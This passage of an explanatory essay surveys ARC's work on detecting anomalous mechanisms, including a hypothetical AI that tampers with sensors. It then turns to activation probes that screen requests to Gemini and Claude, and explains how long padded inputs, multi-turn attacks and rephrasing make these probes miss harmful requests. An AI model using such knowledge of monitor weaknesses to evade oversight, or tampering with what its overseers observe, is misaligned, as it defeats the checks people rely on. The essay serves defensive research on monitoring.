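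Kumar later argued that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone and yet predicts its appearance for the usual reason, but ARC seems to treat that knowledge as making the reason different. Christiano disagreed, arguing that researchers can look for cases where a model plainly distinguishes two situations but no heuristic argument does. He added that once a working method exists, they can also test it on models known to have a second mechanism. Both of Christiano's points seem right to me in principle, but neither test is possible until someone defines what counts as an explanation.

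### Good outcomes for new reasons

The program can also raise a false alarm about something harmless or even desirable. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted situation, a clever new defence against a robber is an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the program would flag it along with tampering. Another commenter thought this would be the typical case, since people want AI to do new things. For example, a cure for an untreatable cancer can't work for the normal reason, because no earlier treatment has worked.

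Christiano replied that the owner should ask about a later step. The patient may be healthy for an entirely new reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. To separate these steps, ARC's post suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is in place, just as on trusted inputs. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings no longer share that cause. The program would therefore check whether the sensors still agree because the diamond is in place.

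ARC put this idea aside until it had a better definition of explanation. In a later discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a former ARC researcher's critique, a current ARC researcher still listed false positives among the objections that worried him most.

### Estimating behaviour from structure

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more concrete problem, which is to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. It calls the belief that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. If an estimator $G$ may use about as much computation as $N$ runs of the network $f$, its error should satisfy, on average,

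$$(G - \mathbb E[f])^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N},$$

which is what $N$ random samples would achieve. The estimator may also read an explanation of the network, whose length can be at most proportional to the number of weights.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means it cannot assume that a network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits, a rough argument puts its average output at 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust the initial estimate only for those hundred inputs out of 1,048,576, giving about 0.0001, unless the explanation includes a reason for the other outputs to be 1 as well. This would be a poor estimate for most networks, but it prevents good behavior on tested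 inputs from counting, by itself, as evidence of good behavior on untested ones.

Structure can also make the probabilities of rare events much easier to estimate. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The estimate holds only for inputs on which the conditions are independent. If a new source of inputs made them occur together, the probability could be as high as one in a million.

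ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate weighted sums with a step that usually sets negative numbers to zero. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's means, variances and higher-order correlations from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. It also sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

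However, these networks had random weights. Training can make particular high-order correlations important, and the method does not track them. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes several other random problems on which ARC has matched sampling. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu offer at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, again for random networks.

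Even tiny trained networks remain difficult. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC would consider matching sampling a major breakthrough for most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters.

Real inputs add a further difficulty, because researchers cannot work out from a model's weights how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC plans to learn such facts from data and then derive the model's behaviour from them. If this worked, researchers could change the description of the inputs and calculate how the behaviour would change, which is the kind of prediction that a domain of validity requires.

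Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of ARC's research agenda. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in June 2026, says that the work is mostly set aside for now and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Christiano returned to lead ARC two months later. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding this explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

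## Activation probes in deployed assistants

Developers already monitor deployed chatbots with activation probes, which are simpler than the detector of unusual mechanisms that ARC has mostly set aside. A probe reads activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so running one adds almost no computation. It detects a pattern that accompanied certain labels in the probe's training data, whether or not the chatbot uses that pattern. Developers determine where a probe is reliable by measuring how often it is wrong on several kinds of input.

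### Screening requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes Google now runs in its Gemini products. Detection is difficult because harmless requests can look much like harmful ones, as when a student asks how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

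Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts. Nearly all the prompts were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They then tested the probes on other kinds of prompt, including long ones that consisted mostly of code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 10,000 for the short attacks. They set each probe's alarm threshold using separate prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

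The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. It missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones.

### The arithmetic of long inputs

For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the simplest probe calculates

$$s = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where $w$ is the direction it learned in training. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 10, each ordinary token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above zero. A harmful passage of 50 tokens contributes 500 to the sum. In a text of 500 tokens, the other 450 tokens contribute −450, so the average is 0.1 and the probe raises an alarm. In a text of 50,000 tokens, the others contribute −49,950 and the average is −0.989, almost the same as for a harmless text. This probe stops detecting the passage at 550 tokens.

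An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. If it gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, it can detect the same passage in a text of up to 50,050 tokens. The weights must add up to one, so a long enough text still dilutes the passage.

A third design averages over short windows, such as ten tokens, and takes the highest average. Some windows lie entirely inside the harmful passage, so the score is 10 however long the text is.

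| Length of text | Plain average | Attention-weighted average | Highest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 50,000 | −0.989 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 900,000 | −0.999 | −0.94 | 10 |

Taking the maximum score across windows makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because each additional window is another chance to exceed the threshold. Suppose one in a million windows of harmless text exceeds it. If the windows were independent, a text of 500 tokens would cause a false alarm about 0.05% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

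Text length therefore plays a role here like that of momentum in an effective theory. An operator can measure the length before running the probe and, for a given probe design, work out which kind of error will grow as the text gets longer.

### What helped with long inputs

The measured error rates mostly fit this arithmetic.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
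|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Kramár and colleagues selected the fourth design for further tests, which applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. They write at one point that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results the ordinary attention probe raised none on harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks. Some designs that take a maximum did have a problem with false alarms, and one of them flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of long ones.

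Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected design, trained only on short prompts, did nearly as well. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, found another design that missed 4.8% of long attacks. Unlike the ordinary training procedure, its search used some long prompts to compare designs.

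Neither remedy solved the problem of multi-turn conversations, where the selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks. The probe also missed 42% of the prompts in a set written to be hard to detect.

These error rates depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight, the same design flagged 0.4% of harmless long prompts but missed 10% of long attacks and 17% of short ones. A statement of the probe's range would therefore need to specify the threshold and a tolerance for each kind of error.

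The best way to combine tokens also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. Attention and averaging did best for this task, and taking the highest-scoring window generally did worse. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a request for an attack can be a single sentence.

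### Trained on some datasets, tested on others

Many differences between datasets are harder to measure than length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to distinguish a collection of harmful questions from a collection of harmless instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but detected only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in another collection, HarmBench.

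Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. Most of these false positives disappeared when the researchers also rephrased the harmless requests, so the probes had apparently learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful collection.

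Narrow training data probably explains part of the collapse, judging by results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on which collection of harmful prompts they were trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a probe for the same model on 16 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, and it caught 43%.

A probe's performance on new data also depends on its threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) mainly measured how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and reported an AUC-ROC of 0.81 on HarmBench with Llama, again with a probe that wasn't trained on that dataset. A probe can therefore still rank new prompts usefully when its old threshold no longer works. But an operator without labelled examples of the new data can't tell where to move the threshold.

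Fomin's main experiment left out each of 17 datasets in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. For Llama, the AUC-ROC was 0.912 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The Llama probe's accuracy varied widely by dataset, from 43% on HarmBench to 99.6% on a collection of harmless instructions. Results on the same dataset also differed sharply between models. On a set of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama and none with the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

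One likely cause is that the activations also reveal which dataset a prompt comes from. A simple classifier identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time, and in many of the datasets every prompt has the same label. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including removing the directions that best identify the dataset, and none came close to eliminating the gap. He does not claim to have shown that these dataset-specific signals cause the gap.

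David and Fomin followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC-ROC on left-out datasets by up to about 4 points on average, and by 10 points on HarmBench with Llama. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the request to classify seems to matter more than the stated criterion.

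*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that larger training sets narrow the gap between training data and a strict held-out test. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe fitted to competition maths problems scored 0.630 on school-level ones, while a version that describes activations relative to a set of reference examples scored 0.753.

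McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and records of mental health conversations. The average AUC-ROC was above 0.91. However, at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may have partly learned GPT-4o's particular way of labelling stakes.

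### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A developer can use a probe for the easy cases and a language model for the rest. With two thresholds $t_0 < t_1$, a prompt with probe score $s$ is treated as follows:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le t_0,\\ \text{ask the larger model} & \text{if } t_0 < s < t_1,\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge t_1. \end{cases}$$

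A rule for when not to trust a probe can determine which prompts go to a larger model instead. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. (An appendix gives the share as about 3%.) The combination can outperform the larger model because the probe is sometimes right where the larger model is wrong.

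Anthropic has a similar system for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the earlier design, which ran a language model on every exchange.

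Both rules use the probe's score to determine when its classification needs checking. This works for borderline cases but can fail outside the probe's range. In the example above, suppose the developer defers every text with an average between −0.5 and 0.5 to a larger model. The larger model then checks the harmful text of 500 tokens, which scores 0.1. The harmful text of 50,000 tokens scores −0.989, far below the cutoff for deferral, so the probe classifies it as harmless and the larger model never checks it.

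McKenzie and colleagues used another rule, which sends the larger model a fixed share of conversations, those with scores closest to the median. Their test sets contained equal numbers of high- and low-stakes conversations, so the median was a reasonable estimate of the boundary between them. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would be the score of a typical low-stakes one, and the rule would mostly send the larger model conversations that don't need checking.

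The model that receives deferred prompts can also miss long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of them, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%, so deferring long prompts to Flash Lite would not help much.

### Is testing on many kinds of data enough?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes judging methods by their results on stand-in tasks. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with simple tools such as probes and developing more complicated ones only if those fail. Applied to monitoring, this suggests that a developer does not need to know what a probe's direction represents, as long as they measure the probe's errors on many realistic kinds of input and add new kinds as they turn up.

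The team's work with sparse autoencoders supports this view, since they expected probes on the autoencoders' features to generalise better until tests showed otherwise. Testing can also lead quickly to a fix. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes with only 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used.

The main objection to a list of tested distributions is that it leaves out what happens between or beyond them. The Gemini tests covered attacks of under 10,000 tokens and prompts close to a million tokens long, but many real documents fall in between. For the plain average, the formula covers that range, because it shows that a passage of a given size becomes harder to detect as the text grows. Someone who knew the formula could have predicted the failure before running any test. No comparable formula exists for a change of language, profession or writing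 style.

Leaving out one dataset at a time gives a pragmatist a partial answer, because it measures how a probe does on data it was not trained on. If the next dataset were drawn in the same way as Fomin's 17, the probe would have about a 1 in 18 chance of doing worse on it than on all 17, by the same counting argument that physicists use for the next term in a series. But new products and new kinds of misuse are not random draws from a list of public datasets. Fomin warns that even a small gap between the two kinds of test does not guarantee safety in deployment, and recommends continued testing as traffic changes.

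A developer could also record the range of lengths, languages and numbers of turns in the test data, and send every input outside that range to a larger model regardless of the probe's score. If the tests had stopped at 10,000 tokens, this check would have caught the diluted passage of 50,000 tokens. It would miss a change in anything the developer had not thought to record, such as the phrasing that misled Wang and colleagues' probes.
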